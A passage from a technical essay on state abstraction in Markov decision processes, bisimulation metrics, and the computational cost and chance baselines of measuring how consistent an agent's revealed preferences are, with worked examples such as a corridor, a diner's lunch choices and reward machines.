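A planner can often work with less detail. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged five types of state abstraction in a hierarchy, which Abel's thesis describes in full. Any grouping that meets the condition in one row of the table also meets the conditions in the rows below it, so lower rows allow coarser groupings. An action's value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking it.

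| What merged states must share | What the merger can lose |
|---|---|
| Rewards, and chances of moving to each block | Which of the merged states the agent is in |
| The value of every action under every policy | When rewards arrive and which block comes next |
| The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterward | How well other policies would do |
| The best action and its value | How much worse the other actions are |
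| The best action | How much the best action is worth |

The first row is bisimulation. To see how the second differs, suppose one state pays $9 immediately and another pays $10 a step later, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, both are worth $9 under every policy, so the second row allows merging them, but bisimulation doesn't because their immediate rewards differ.

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman illustrate the lower rows with an agent that moves around a grid and can turn up two dials, called "color" and "counter". Turning up the counter always loses the same amount of reward, while turning up the color loses more at higher settings. To know the value of every action, a planner needs the color and both of the agent's coordinates, but not the counter. To know only the best action and its value, it can drop the color too, because turning up the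 color is never the best move. For the best action alone, one coordinate is enough. If each dial has d settings, the number of states is proportional to d² with both dials, proportional to d without the counter, and independent of d without either.

Walsh and colleagues report that planning with merged states yields an optimal policy for the first four types of merging but can yield a worse one for the fifth. Q-learning, a method that learns the values of actions from experience, is reliable for the first three. For the fourth, its estimates may never settle unless the agent's way of acting stays fixed, although the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal. For the fifth, it can settle on a bad policy.

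In the corridor, the best action is to walk on from positions 1 and 2 and to stay in position 3, so the fifth type of abstraction needs only two blocks. The other four need three because the positions have different values (8.1, 9 and 10 with γ = 0.9).

### Nearly interchangeable states

Exact equality is a strict requirement. In an example from Ferns and colleagues, only one state gives a reward, and two other states are bisimilar only if they have exactly the same chance of leading to it. If one had a 50% chance and the other a 50.1% chance, they would not be bisimilar. People usually estimate such probabilities from data, so exact matches are rare.

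Ferns and colleagues therefore measure how different two states are. Their measure is called a bisimulation metric. A common version, which appears in Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, is

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γW(s, s′, a) ].

The last term compares where the action leads from each state. W is the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one state's next-state probabilities into the other's, where each bit of probability moved is multiplied by the distance d between the states it moves between. Since d is defined in terms of itself, you can compute it by starting with every distance at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly. With γ below 1, the distances converge to a single solution, in which the distance between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

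Moves in the corridor are certain, so W is the distance between the two next states. With γ = 0.9, positions 2 and 3 are 10 apart, because an agent could stay in either one forever and the difference of 1 per step would add up to 10. Their values differ by only 1, since an agent in position 2 can walk to position 3 in one step. The metric is an upper limit on differences in value, but it can be loose because it allows for actions that no sensible agent would take.

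A version that Pablo Castro introduced in 2020 compares only what a particular policy does. For an agent that walks to position 3 and stays there, the distances equal the differences in value: 0.9 between positions 1 and 2, 1 between 2 and 3, and 1.9 between 1 and 3. Allen and colleagues point out that this version needs recalculating when the policy changes, which is awkward while an agent is learning. This matters less to an observer testing a finished agent.

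Without discounting, the distance between positions 2 and 3 would have to be 1 more than itself, which is impossible for a finite number. Many goal-reaching tasks have no natural discount factor, so Zurek and colleagues instead define distance through a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there, and a matcher replies with an action in the other state. The challenger scores the difference in rewards, and play continues from the next pair of states. The distance is the total score when both play as well as possible. It always exists but can be infinite, so Zurek and colleagues also design one-directional versions that stay finite in many more environments, including those where the agent can reach any state from any other.

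Merging all states within some distance ε of each other may not give a unique coarsest grouping, because "within ε" isn't transitive, as with the thresholds for telic states. For the agent that stays in position 3, with ε = 1, the observer can merge position 1 with 2 or 2 with 3, but not all three. Even-Dar and Mansour prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximate model is also computationally hard. Abel's thesis describes a way to restore transitivity by rounding values up to fixed steps and merging states whose rounded values match. With steps of 1, however, this merges states with values 0.01 and 0.99 but separates states with values 0.99 and 1.01.

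How much reward can an approximate merger cost? Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider an agent that plans with merged states and then follows its plan in the original MDP, where each reward is between 0 and 1. If the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε, the agent loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

If instead it is their rewards and transition probabilities that differ by at most ε, the limit is

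2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of states. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so a limit above that is meaningless. With γ = 0.9, the limit for action values is useful only if ε is below 0.05, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10. The limit for rewards and probabilities requires ε to be below about 0.0009 for six states and 0.000006 for a thousand. These are guarantees for the worst case, and an agent may lose much less in practice.

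### Soft groupings

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) replaces sharp blocks with soft ones, so that a state can belong to several blocks with different probabilities. It also groups actions, because the same move can have different names in different states. For example, taking the next step while walking means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted.

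The method comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far someone can compress data for a given loss of accuracy. It looks for the grouping that minimizes

(information kept about states) + λ × (information kept about actions) + β × (average distortion).

Distortion measures how much the rewards and later consequences change when a block's representative replaces the original state and action. λ sets how strongly the method compresses the actions. Increasing β makes the grouping finer. At β = 0, accuracy has no weight, so the best solution keeps no information and is again the one-block description. With sharp blocks and no distortion, the method recovers exact bisimulation.

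Rosas proves that the error in an agent's value estimates is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error. The learning error reflects how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error reflects what the simplification left out. An agent should therefore start with a coarse grouping and refine it once the learning error is about as small as the abstraction error. In tests on small problems, agents performed almost optimally with much of the information about states and actions removed.

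The revealed-preference graph requires sharp blocks, so the index can't use soft groupings directly. But an observer could examine the same kind of trade-off by plotting how many contradictory choices remain after each additional split, instead of demanding perfect consistency.

### Descriptions that predict only themselves

Many systems learn their own abstraction from camera images or other detailed observations. An obvious approach is to train a neural network φ that turns each observation x into a short summary φ(x), along with a model that predicts the next summary from the current one and the agent's action. Allen and colleagues warn that this can easily end with φ(x) = 0 for every observation. The model then predicts perfectly, because φ produces both its input and the summary it has to predict. This is the one-block description again. Like Maurice's single block, which contains no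 cycles, it avoids errors by making no distinctions.

Training the model to predict rewards as well helps if rewards are frequent. Another remedy is to make the summary predict the next image, but then it has to keep every visible detail, even irrelevant ones like the wallpaper.

Allen and colleagues use two other tasks: inferring the agent's action from two consecutive summaries, and distinguishing real pairs of consecutive states from fake ones. A constant summary would fail at both. On a 6 × 6 grid observed only as images, an agent trained on these summaries did as well as one given its exact position, although the summaries had been learned without rewards.

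Inferring the action plays much the same role as the choice-preserving condition. If two actions from the same state lead to the same summary, nobody can infer which one the agent took. A summary from which the action can always be inferred therefore distinguishes the result the agent chose from those it rejected. But it may also distinguish two rejected results that are equally bad, so it can be much finer than the index requires.

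### Predicting an agent and stating its preference

Suppose an observer watches an agent in the corridor without knowing the rewards. The agent walks to position 3 and stays there, whatever the wallpaper's color. How many blocks does the observer need?

Two blocks are enough to predict the agent's next action, since the agent walks in positions 1 and 2 and stays in position 3. To predict its whole sequence of actions, the observer can apply partition refinement with the agent's actions in place of rewards. This splits positions 1 and 2 into separate blocks, giving three in total, because the agent walks again after leaving position 1 but stays after leaving position 2.

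For the agent's preference, let each run last ten steps, and let the outcome be the agent's final position. From every starting point the agent ends in position 3, though it could have ended in position 1 or 2. The graph has arrows from 3 to 1 and from 3 to 2, so two blocks are enough, "at 3" and "not at 3". (If the outcome were the position after a single step, the agent would also choose 2 over 1, and the observer would need three blocks. This is another reason to choose outcomes that come well after the decisions.)

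The two blocks needed to predict the agent's next action happen to be the same two needed to describe its preference. If the ceiling in position 2 were so low that the agent had to crawl, predicting its next action would take three blocks, but describing its preference would still take two.

An agent that never stops walking around the loop shows how far prediction and preference can come apart:

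| Blocks needed for | Agent that stays in position 3 | Agent that keeps circling |
|---|---|---|
| Its next action | 2 | 1 |
| Its whole course of actions | 3 | 1 |
| Its preference among final positions | 2 | None will do |

We can predict everything the circling agent will do from a single block containing every position, because the agent always walks on. But after ten steps, an agent that started in position 1 is in position 2, one that started in 2 is in 3, and one that started in 3 is in 1. The agent could have ended anywhere from each start, so across the three starts it has chosen every position over every other. No grouping of the positions is both consistent and choice-preserving.

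If we used the number of blocks in the coarsest bisimulation as the index, the circling agent would look more goal-directed than the agent that heads for position 3. The merging and splitting counts give the opposite result. Both counts are 0 for the agent that heads for position 3, so it scores 1, and both are 2 for the circling agent, so it scores 0. The taxi traveler made a similar circle but scored 0.5, only because the observer compared each ride with staying put for one step.

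Bisimulation can still help an observer make the starting list of outcomes. If the observer refines the list by what every action would do, instead of by what the agent does, the result doesn't depend on the agent's choices. Starting from position alone, this refinement would keep the three positions and drop the wallpaper. For an agent that faces several tasks, the observer could use a rule from Walsh and colleagues, who keep a feature for new tasks if it mattered in any earlier task.

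Refinement may drop something the agent cares about. Suppose the agent can repaint the corridor and always paints red walls blue. If the starting features include only position, refinement merges the two colors, and every decision to repaint disappears from the graph.

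## Computing the coarsest consistent description

An observer with a starting list of outcomes and a record of choices could find the index by trying every possible description, but this is impractical for long lists. There are 52 ways to sort five outcomes into blocks, 115,975 ways to sort ten, and about 50 trillion ways to sort twenty. Fast methods exist for the merging count and for exact bisimulation. Probably no fast method works for every case of the splitting count, but many real cases are manageable.

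Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the amount of data. In linear time, twice the data takes about twice as long. In polynomial time, the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data, such as its cube. Exponential-time methods soon become impractical, because each extra outcome multiplies the running time.

### The easy cases

To test a description for cycles, the observer can repeatedly remove blocks with no incoming arrows, as when ranking the blocks. If any blocks are left at the end, the description has a cycle. The test takes linear time if the observer keeps a count of the arrows that point to each block, because it then handles each arrow only once. A choice from a menu of m options adds at most m − 1 arrows, so the work per choice grows at most linearly with the length of the menu.

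Checking purchases for consistency takes longer because the observer has to compare every basket with every other, but the time is still polynomial. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, credit the economist Hal Varian with a polynomial-time method for testing GARP, published in 1982.

The merging count is also easy to compute. Outcomes have to merge when paths of arrows lead both ways between them, and mathematicians call each group of such outcomes a strongly connected component. An algorithm by Robert Tarjan finds all the components in linear time. If n labels form c components, the merging count is n − c.

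Computing an exact bisimulation takes polynomial time. Each split in partition refinement adds at least one block, and there can't be more blocks than states, so the procedure makes at most |S| − 1 splits. Before each split, the observer adds up the chances of moving from every state to every block under every action, which takes at most |S|² × |A| additions, where |A| is the number of actions. The total is at most about |S|³ × |A|, or four billion additions for a thousand states and four actions. The number of states can be a problem, though, because thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion states.

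### Why the splitting count is hard

If the observer may split a label by any feature of the occasion, the splitting count k equals the size of the smallest set of labels that includes at least one from every cycle, called a minimum feedback vertex set. Computing k is therefore exactly as hard as finding the size of that set.

Any graph of arrows between labels can come from choices on two-option menus. For each arrow from x to y, the agent is offered x and y and chooses x. If there is also an arrow from y to x, the same menu appears twice with different choices. A fast method for the splitting count would therefore find the smallest feedback vertex set in every graph. The problem is just as hard if no menu may appear twice. Adding a new label m in the middle of each arrow turns x → y into x → m → y, so no two labels have arrows both ways. Removing m breaks no cycle that removing x wouldn't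 also break, because every cycle through m passes through x.

Richard Karp proved in 1972 that the feedback vertex set problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, it's easy to check that five given labels break every cycle, but finding five that do may be hard. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The feedback vertex set problem remains NP-complete even when each point has at most two incoming and two outgoing arrows, according to *The PACE 2022 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge* (Großmann, Heuer and colleagues, 2022). An agent's choices can therefore be hard to analyze even if it chose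 each outcome over at most two others and chose at most two others over it.

The difficulty depends mainly on k, not on the number of labels. Whether this was so remained an open question for nearly two decades, as Lokshtanov, Saurabh and Xue (2026) recount in *Single-Exponential Algorithms for Directed Feedback Vertex Set on Planar Digraphs*. The best methods now take time proportional to the size of the graph, multiplied by roughly k! (the product of the whole numbers up to k). k! is 120 for k = 5, 3.6 million for k = 10 and about 2 × 10¹⁸ for k = 20. The computation is therefore manageable for an agent that needs only a few splits, even if the list of outcomes is long.

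As of September 2026, it was still an open question whether the factor k! could be replaced by a fixed number raised to the power k. Lokshtanov and colleagues achieve a factor of about 4.24ᵏ for planar graphs, which can be drawn without any arrows crossing. But preference graphs are rarely planar. If an observer compares every pair of just five outcomes, some arrows must cross.

### A worked example

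Suppose a diner makes six choices, each from a menu of two lunches. They take a burger over pizza, pizza over curry, and curry over a burger. They also take curry over noodles, noodles over tacos, and tacos over curry. The graph has two cycles that overlap at the curry:

burger → pizza → curry → burger

curry → noodles → tacos → curry

Paths lead from every lunch to every other, so the lunches form one strongly connected component and the merging count is 4, the maximum for five labels.

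For the splitting count, the observer can shrink the graph using rules that don't change the answer. Meiburg (2022), in *Reduction Rules and ILP Are All You Need*, uses several, and three of them are enough here:

1. Separate the strongly connected components, because no cycle passes through more than one. All five lunches are in the same component, so nothing changes.
2. If a point has only one incoming arrow, absorb it into the point the arrow comes from. The only arrow to the burger comes from the curry, so every cycle through the burger also passes through the curry, and removing the curry is at least as good. Absorbing the burger leaves an arrow from curry to pizza.
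3. Apply the same rule to the pizza, whose only incoming arrow now comes from the curry. The arrow from pizza to curry becomes an arrow from curry to itself.
4. If a point has an arrow to itself, include it in the set, because nothing else can break that cycle. The observer therefore removes the curry.

Only noodles → tacos remains, which is not a cycle. So k = 1, and the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Splitting the curry gives the ranking "curry when taken", burger, pizza, noodles, tacos, "curry when left", which fits all six choices. The observer can now look for an explanation for the split. Perhaps the restaurant made the curry much hotter on the days the diner refused it.

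### Choosing features from a fixed list

An observer who chose the allowed features in advance may want to add whole features, such as "taking the last one", instead of splitting labels one at a time. Finding the smallest set of features that makes behavior consistent is also NP-hard.

Suppose an agent has contradicted itself about several separate pairs of options. For each contradiction, the observer lists the features that differed between the two occasions. The features they add must include at least one from every list, or some contradiction would remain. This is the hitting set problem, and any instance of it can arise this way. With few features, though, the observer can test every combination. Fifteen features have 32,768 combinations, and checking each one for cycles takes linear time.

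### Purchases

Economists face the feedback vertex set problem when they compute the Houtman–Maks index, because they have to find the fewest purchases to discard so that the rest are consistent. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* proves that the difficulty depends on the number of goods. With two goods, every cycle includes two purchases that directly contradict each other, so economists only have to discard at least one purchase from each such pair, and they can find the fewest to discard in polynomial time. With three goods, the problem is NP-complete. With as many goods as purchases, any graph can arise.

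Testing survey responses for consistency is likewise computationally easier than measuring how consistent they are. He and Hu consider someone who answers the same questions in several rounds, each under a different constraint, and ask whether a single ideal set of answers could explain all the responses. A direct test would check 2ⁿ patterns for n rounds. He and Hu prove that it is enough to check at most 2(m + 1)n patterns, where m is the number of questions. For ten questions and twenty rounds, this reduces about a million patterns to at most 440. But when the responses fail the test, finding the largest set of rounds that would pass is NP-hard.

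For some kinds of preferences, even testing whether behavior is consistent is hard. A shopper has separable preferences if their ranking of food baskets doesn't depend on what else they buy. Two equally good food baskets then count as the same outcome, so separability is an assumption about how coarsely the shopper describes outcomes. The observer doesn't know in advance which baskets are equally good. *Testing for Separability Is Hard* (Echenique, 2014) proves that deciding whether purchases fit any such preferences is NP-complete, even with only nine goods.

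The proof turns a logic puzzle into a record of purchases. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of food baskets that the purchases leave unranked. A shopper with separable preferences must rank the two baskets the same way whatever else is in the cart, so the ranking can stand for "true" or "false". Each condition in the puzzle becomes a set of purchases whose implied preferences form a cycle only if the condition is false. The purchases therefore fit separable preferences exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

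Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, argue that much of this difficulty comes from requiring that a test never reject a shopper who fits the model. If purchases change smoothly with prices, allowing some chance of wrongly rejecting one makes the computation easier.

### Rankings and approximate groupings

The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proved that the measure Kalai and colleagues proposed, the smallest number of rankings that explains a set of choices, is also hard to compute in general. This can be shown using graph coloring, the NP-hard problem of coloring the points of a graph with as few colors as possible so that no two linked points share a color.

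Each point becomes an option and has its own menu, which contains that point, all the points linked to it, and one dummy option that appears on no other menu. The agent chooses that point from the menu. If two points are linked, the agent has chosen each of them over the other, so no single ranking explains both choices. If no two points in a group are linked, one ranking explains all the choices of points in that group. Each ranking therefore acts as a color, and the fewest rankings needed to explain all the choices equals the fewest colors needed to give linked points different colors.

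When every menu has two options, the minimum number of rankings needed to explain an agent's choices is easy to compute but nearly useless as a measure of inconsistency. Any ranking and its reverse together explain every choice, so this number is 1 for a consistent agent and 2 for all others. The splitting count distinguishes many more levels of inconsistency on the same data, but it is NP-hard to compute.

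Graph coloring also explains why it is hard to merge similar states into as few blocks as possible. Suppose two states may share a block only if the value of every action differs by at most ε between them. For any list of pairs that must stay apart, there is an MDP in which exactly those pairs differ by more than ε. It has one action for each state i, and every action ends the run. Action i pays 0 in state i, 2ε in the states that must stay apart from i, and ε everywhere else. If the states are vertices and the pairs that must stay apart are edges, the blocks are the colors of a graph coloring. The rounding method in Abel's thesis avoids this search by grouping states whose rounded values match, but it may not find the fewest blocks.

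### Behavior that depends on history

Sometimes the observer has to add a memory of earlier events to the description. The agent that never changed direction on a grid, for example, made sense only once each state included its last move. A reward machine is a general way to add such a memory. It has a few nodes, a starting node, a rule for which node comes next after each kind of event, and a reward for each transition. If the observer tracks the current node along with the state of the MDP, the reward no longer depends on anything earlier, which makes it Markov.

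*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses the example of a robot that patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D, in that order on a 4 × 4 grid. In the same square, the robot should sometimes head for B and sometimes for D, so no reward that depends only on its square can explain its behavior. A reward machine with four nodes, one for each room that could come next, is enough to explain it.

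Shehab and colleagues find the smallest machine from behavior alone, without seeing the rewards or the nodes. They assume that the observer knows which kind of event each state represents, and how likely the agent is to take each action in each state after every sequence of events up to some length. Their method has four steps:

1. Find pairs of histories after which the agent acts differently in the same state. The two histories in each pair must lead to different nodes.
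2. Start with a single node, and ask a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, whether any machine of that size keeps all these pairs apart.
3. If there is none, add a node and try again. The first machine that works is also the smallest.
4. Find rewards for the machine that make the agent's behavior optimal.

In the patrol task, the observer ignored how long the robot stayed in each room, and histories of up to six events then gave 7,264 conflicting pairs. The solver took 0.81 seconds and found the true machine, apart from the names of the nodes. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² are always long enough, where u is the largest number of nodes the machine could have. For the patrol robot that would be 256 events, far more than the six that were enough here.

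The smallest machine can leave out a distinction that matters to the task. In another example, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then a second one, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeds, it receives a reward forever. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets a small reward at once and nothing afterward. In both cases its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. The true machine has four nodes, but a three-node machine also fits the behavior because the robot acts the same way after success and failure.

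The number of nodes has the same weakness as an index that the number of blocks in a bisimulation has. It measures how much memory an observer needs to predict the agent, not whether the agent's preferences are consistent. For example, the agent that keeps circling the corridor always walks on, so one node can reproduce its behavior.

Finding the smallest machine is NP-hard in the worst case, again because it involves graph coloring. Some pairs of histories conflict and need different nodes. Other pairs never lead to a common state, so they can share a node whatever the agent does. The observer has to assign histories to as few nodes as possible without putting conflicting histories in the same one.

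The 2025 method requires someone to label the squares by room first. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. Its solver sorts the squares into groups and builds the machine at the same time. In the patrol task, it recovered the four rooms. In a warehouse task, a robot had to go back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The solver gave each of these three places its own label and grouped all the other squares together. This is close to what the index requires, because the solver found a coarse description from behavior alone.

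But the search takes a lot of memory and time. In the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps gave 414 million conflicting pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes. To use fewer pairs, Shehab and colleagues keep a sample of the machines that fit the evidence and look for two histories that lead to the same node in about half of them and to different nodes in the rest. They then check what the agent does after each history. If it acts differently, they can discard about half of the candidates. This approach needed only 292,000 pairs and cut the average running time from about two hours to one. It still requires a small, finite set of states and exact knowledge of how the agent acts after each history the observer asks about. An evaluator of a real AI system would have to estimate the agent's behavior from a limited number of runs.

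Agents may also need memory because they can't see everything around them, like the traveler choosing between unmarked platforms. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses one automaton for rewards and another for how the world changes. It infers both with the same algorithm, which searches for the smallest automaton that reproduces the observed inputs and outputs.

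### What an evaluator can compute

The table lists the cost of each task.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Test one description for cycles | Linear |
| Merging count | Linear |
| Test purchases for GARP | Polynomial |
| Coarsest exact bisimulation | Polynomial in the number of states |
| Splitting count | NP-hard, but manageable when k is small |
| Fewest features from a fixed list | NP-hard, but manageable when the list is short |
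| Fewest purchases to discard | Polynomial for two goods, NP-hard for three or more |
| Test purchases for separable preferences | NP-complete, even with nine goods |
| Fewest rankings | NP-hard in general, easy for two-option menus |
| Fewest blocks when merging similar states | NP-hard |
| Smallest reward machine | NP-hard |

For the splitting count, the most practical exact method is integer programming, which looks for the best whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. Let x be 1 for each label the observer splits and 0 for the others. The program minimizes the sum of the x's, subject to the condition that they add up to at least 1 on every cycle. For the diner, the two conditions are

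x(burger) + x(pizza) + x(curry) ≥ 1

x(curry) + x(noodles) + x(tacos) ≥ 1.

Setting x(curry) = 1 and the rest to 0 satisfies both.

A large graph can have too many cycles to list. Meiburg therefore starts with some of them, solves the program, looks for cycles that the solution fails to break, adds those and solves again. When no unbroken cycles remain, the solution is exact. This often took two or three rounds, and fewer when Meiburg started with a large random list of cycles.

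Meiburg wrote this program for the 2022 contest that Großmann and colleagues describe, in which exact solvers had 30 minutes per graph. Rules like those in the lunch example completely solved 36 of the 100 test graphs. They reduced another 46 to short lists of cycles, so the solver could work with every cycle from the start. Kiesel and Schidler's solver (*PACE Solver Description*, 2022) also simplified the graphs first, but then used MaxSAT, a version of SAT in which the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible.

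If an observer stops Meiburg's procedure after some round, that round's solution may be too small, because it has to break only the cycles found so far. The agent then looks more consistent than it is. Allowing fractions instead of whole numbers makes the program much faster to solve, but causes the same kind of error. Suppose there are ten labels, and the agent has at some time chosen each one over every other. Setting every x to ½ satisfies all the conditions and gives a total of 5, although the true splitting count is 9. The score would be calculated as 0.44 instead of 0.

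Heuristics, which are quick methods that don't guarantee the best answer, can instead make the agent look less consistent than it is. They find a set of labels that breaks every cycle, but the set may be larger than necessary. One heuristic that Großmann and colleagues tried follows the arrows at random, removes the label it visits most often and repeats. Another builds a ranking of undivided labels by inserting one label at a time where it conflicts with the fewest others and dropping those others. The second was often about ten times as fast as the first. *PACE Solver Description* (Arhire and Diac, 2023) also used a local search, which improves a solution through small changes.

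An observer who runs both kinds of method gets a range for the score. If an unfinished integer program shows that 100 labels need at least 12 splits, and a heuristic finds a set of 14, the score is between 0.86 and 0.88. Without the lower bound, the heuristic's answer could be far from the best one. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* notes that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within 1.36 times the smallest size unless P = NP. But if the agent chooses exactly once between every two labels, a polynomial-time method can guarantee a set at most twice the smallest size.

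Proofs of hardness concern worst-case graphs, and the graphs from an evaluator's data will often be much easier to solve. With 20 labels there are only about a million sets, and a computer can try them all in seconds. Even huge graphs can be easy if they are sparse. Großmann and colleagues' exact solver needed only a few minutes for some real-world graphs with up to 500,000 arrows.

The same solver slowed down drastically on dense graphs, even with only a few thousand arrows. A thorough evaluation could produce such a graph, since comparing every pair of 100 labels gives 4,950 arrows. If the agent is nearly consistent, k is small and the methods for small k should still work. The worst case is when the list is long, every pair is compared and the agent is very inconsistent. The upper and lower limits on the score may then be far apart. An evaluator designing the test can avoid this by starting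 with about 20 broad outcomes instead of hundreds of narrow ones.

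## Checking the score against chance

Even an exact score can mislead, because an agent that chooses at random sometimes looks consistent. Suppose an agent compares every pair among n options once and flips a fair coin each time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives 2^(n(n − 1)/2) equally likely sets of choices. Exactly n! of these contain no cycle, one for each way to rank the options. The chance that the agent's choices contain no cycle is therefore

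n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2).

If an agent chooses at random between each pair of options, the chance that its choices are transitive is 75% for three options, 37.5% for four, about 12% for five, about 2% for six and about one in ten million for ten.

A coin flipper can score fairly high even when its choices contain a cycle. With three options, a coin flipper scores 1 three-quarters of the time and 0.5 the rest of the time, averaging 0.88. With four options, one split is always enough, and the average is 0.79. With five options, the average is 0.73.

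The diner who made six choices among five lunches scored 0.75. This is the lowest possible score on those menus, because the six menus form two triangles that meet at the curry, and splitting the curry removes every cycle whatever the diner chooses. Someone choosing by coin flip would average 0.89. Maurice's 0.5 is also the lowest possible score on his three menus. By contrast, the person who ranked ten cities and slipped once scored 0.89 on 45 comparisons, and fewer than one coin flipper in 18,000 would do as well.

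### The power of a test

The power of a consistency test is the probability that an agent choosing at random fails it. A test that compares every pair among three options has a power of only 25%, while one that uses six options has a power of 98%. Gauthier and colleagues compare a shopper who passes a consistency test based on ten purchases to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing every answer.

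*Predictive Ability* (Boccardi, 2018) gives a very small example. Someone chooses *a* from a menu of *a* and *c*. A single choice can't be inconsistent, so the power is zero. If the observer then offers *a*, *b* and *c* together, only choosing *c* would contradict the first choice, and a random chooser picks *c* one time in three.

Even a hundred choices can't contradict one another if no option appears on more than one menu. The same problem arises with budgets. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) shows two budget lines that never cross, so no pair of purchases could violate GARP, the no-cycle condition for budgets. The test is almost as useless when the lines cross far from where people actually choose.

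### Subtracting the luck

When most shoppers pass a consistency test, economists face the question that Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, set out to answer: is this a success for the theory, or would almost any behavior have passed? They use a measure from the economist Reinhard Selten. Selten's area is the share of all possible behavior that a theory allows. For coin flips between every pair of four options, the area is 37.5%. If the random agent is equally likely to behave in every possible way, the power is 1 minus the area. Beatty and Crawford's measure of predictive success is

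success = pass rate − area.

The adjusted score is the pass rate minus the pass rate expected by chance. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the agents passed no more often than chance. Suppose 90% of agents pass a test on three options and 60% pass a test on six. The chance pass rates are 75% and 2%, so the adjusted scores are 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 and 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. The second result is much better evidence of consistency, even though its pass rate is lower.

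Polisson (2012), in *Goods versus characteristics*, sets out Selten's reasons for subtracting. Let m(r, a) be a measure of success that depends on the pass rate r and the area a. Selten requires three things:

1. m(1, 0) > m(0, 1), so passing the strictest possible test counts for more than failing the most lenient one.
2. m(0, 0) = m(1, 1), so failing a test that nothing could pass counts the same as passing a test that nothing could fail.
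3. The measure for a mixed group is the weighted average of the measures for its parts.

The third requirement means m has the form α + βr + γa. The second then gives γ = −β, and the first makes β positive, so m = α + β(r − a). Every measure that meets the requirements is therefore r − a, up to a choice of zero and unit.

Someone who rejects the third requirement could use the ratio r/a instead, but ratios become unreliable when the area a is tiny. *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck, 2015) tested several models of spending on 671 Spanish households, using eight quarters of purchases in 14 categories. One model had a ratio of 6.7, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.5 to 19.8, and a difference r − a of only 0.001.

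GARP did little better, with a success of 0.012 and a confidence interval that included zero. Judging from the reported figures, about 92% of the households passed, but so did about 90% of simulated shoppers who spent the same amounts at random. A model in which smoking builds up an addiction over time scored 0.15, with an interval that excluded zero. Demuynck also warns that these intervals need large samples. With only ten data sets, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 18% of the time, and the rate fell to 5% only with about 250 data sets. An evaluator comparing ten AI models should therefore not rely on such intervals.

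### Why finer descriptions pass

For purchases, the area depends heavily on the number of goods. Crawford and Tian illustrate this with two budgets that cross. With two goods, a shopper violates GARP only if the choice from each budget lies inside the other. Random choices do this with probability 9/49, so the area is 40/49, or about 0.82. Adding a third good raises it to about 0.95.

They prove that this happens in general. With a fixed number of observations and K goods, the area is at least

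1 − Ce^(−cK),

where C is the number of possible cycles among the observations and c is a positive constant. The share of random behavior that violates GARP therefore shrinks exponentially as K grows.

The theorem assumes that prices, measured relative to the shopper's budget, never differ between two observations by more than a fixed factor. It also assumes that prices keep changing in different proportions for different goods, however many goods there are. More exactly, every possible cycle must have at least one step where the ratio of a good's price in the first observation to its price in the second, averaged across goods, is at least 1 + ε, for some fixed ε above 0.

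Prices can be higher on average at some step of a cycle even though the cycle returns to its starting point. For example, if one good doubles in price and another halves, the ratios are 2 and ½, which average 1.25, and they also average 1.25 in the opposite direction. At such a step, the cycle requires the second basket to have been affordable at the first observation's prices, even though goods cost more then on average. The basket must therefore consist mostly of the goods that were cheaper then. A random basket with many goods rarely does, for the same reason that 100 coin flips rarely give 70 heads.

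The proof is about large numbers of goods and doesn't guarantee that each additional good raises the area. To test realistic numbers of goods, Crawford and Tian simulated random purchases at prices that varied as much as those in grocery data from Denver. With ten observations, the area passed 0.9 at nine goods. With 50 observations, it took more goods for the area to get that high, but it still reached 0.95 by 20 goods.

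With 24 goods and ten observations, the area was 0.9996, so almost no random shopper failed the test. Crawford and Tian then required preferences to be separable between groups of goods, which makes the test stricter by an amount that depends on the grouping.

| Grouping of the 24 goods | Area with separable groups | Area if the groups' utilities must also add up |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of eight | at most 0.73 | 0.66 |
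| Six groups of four | at most 0.07 | 0.005 |

The first column of areas gives upper limits because no fast exact test for separable preferences exists.

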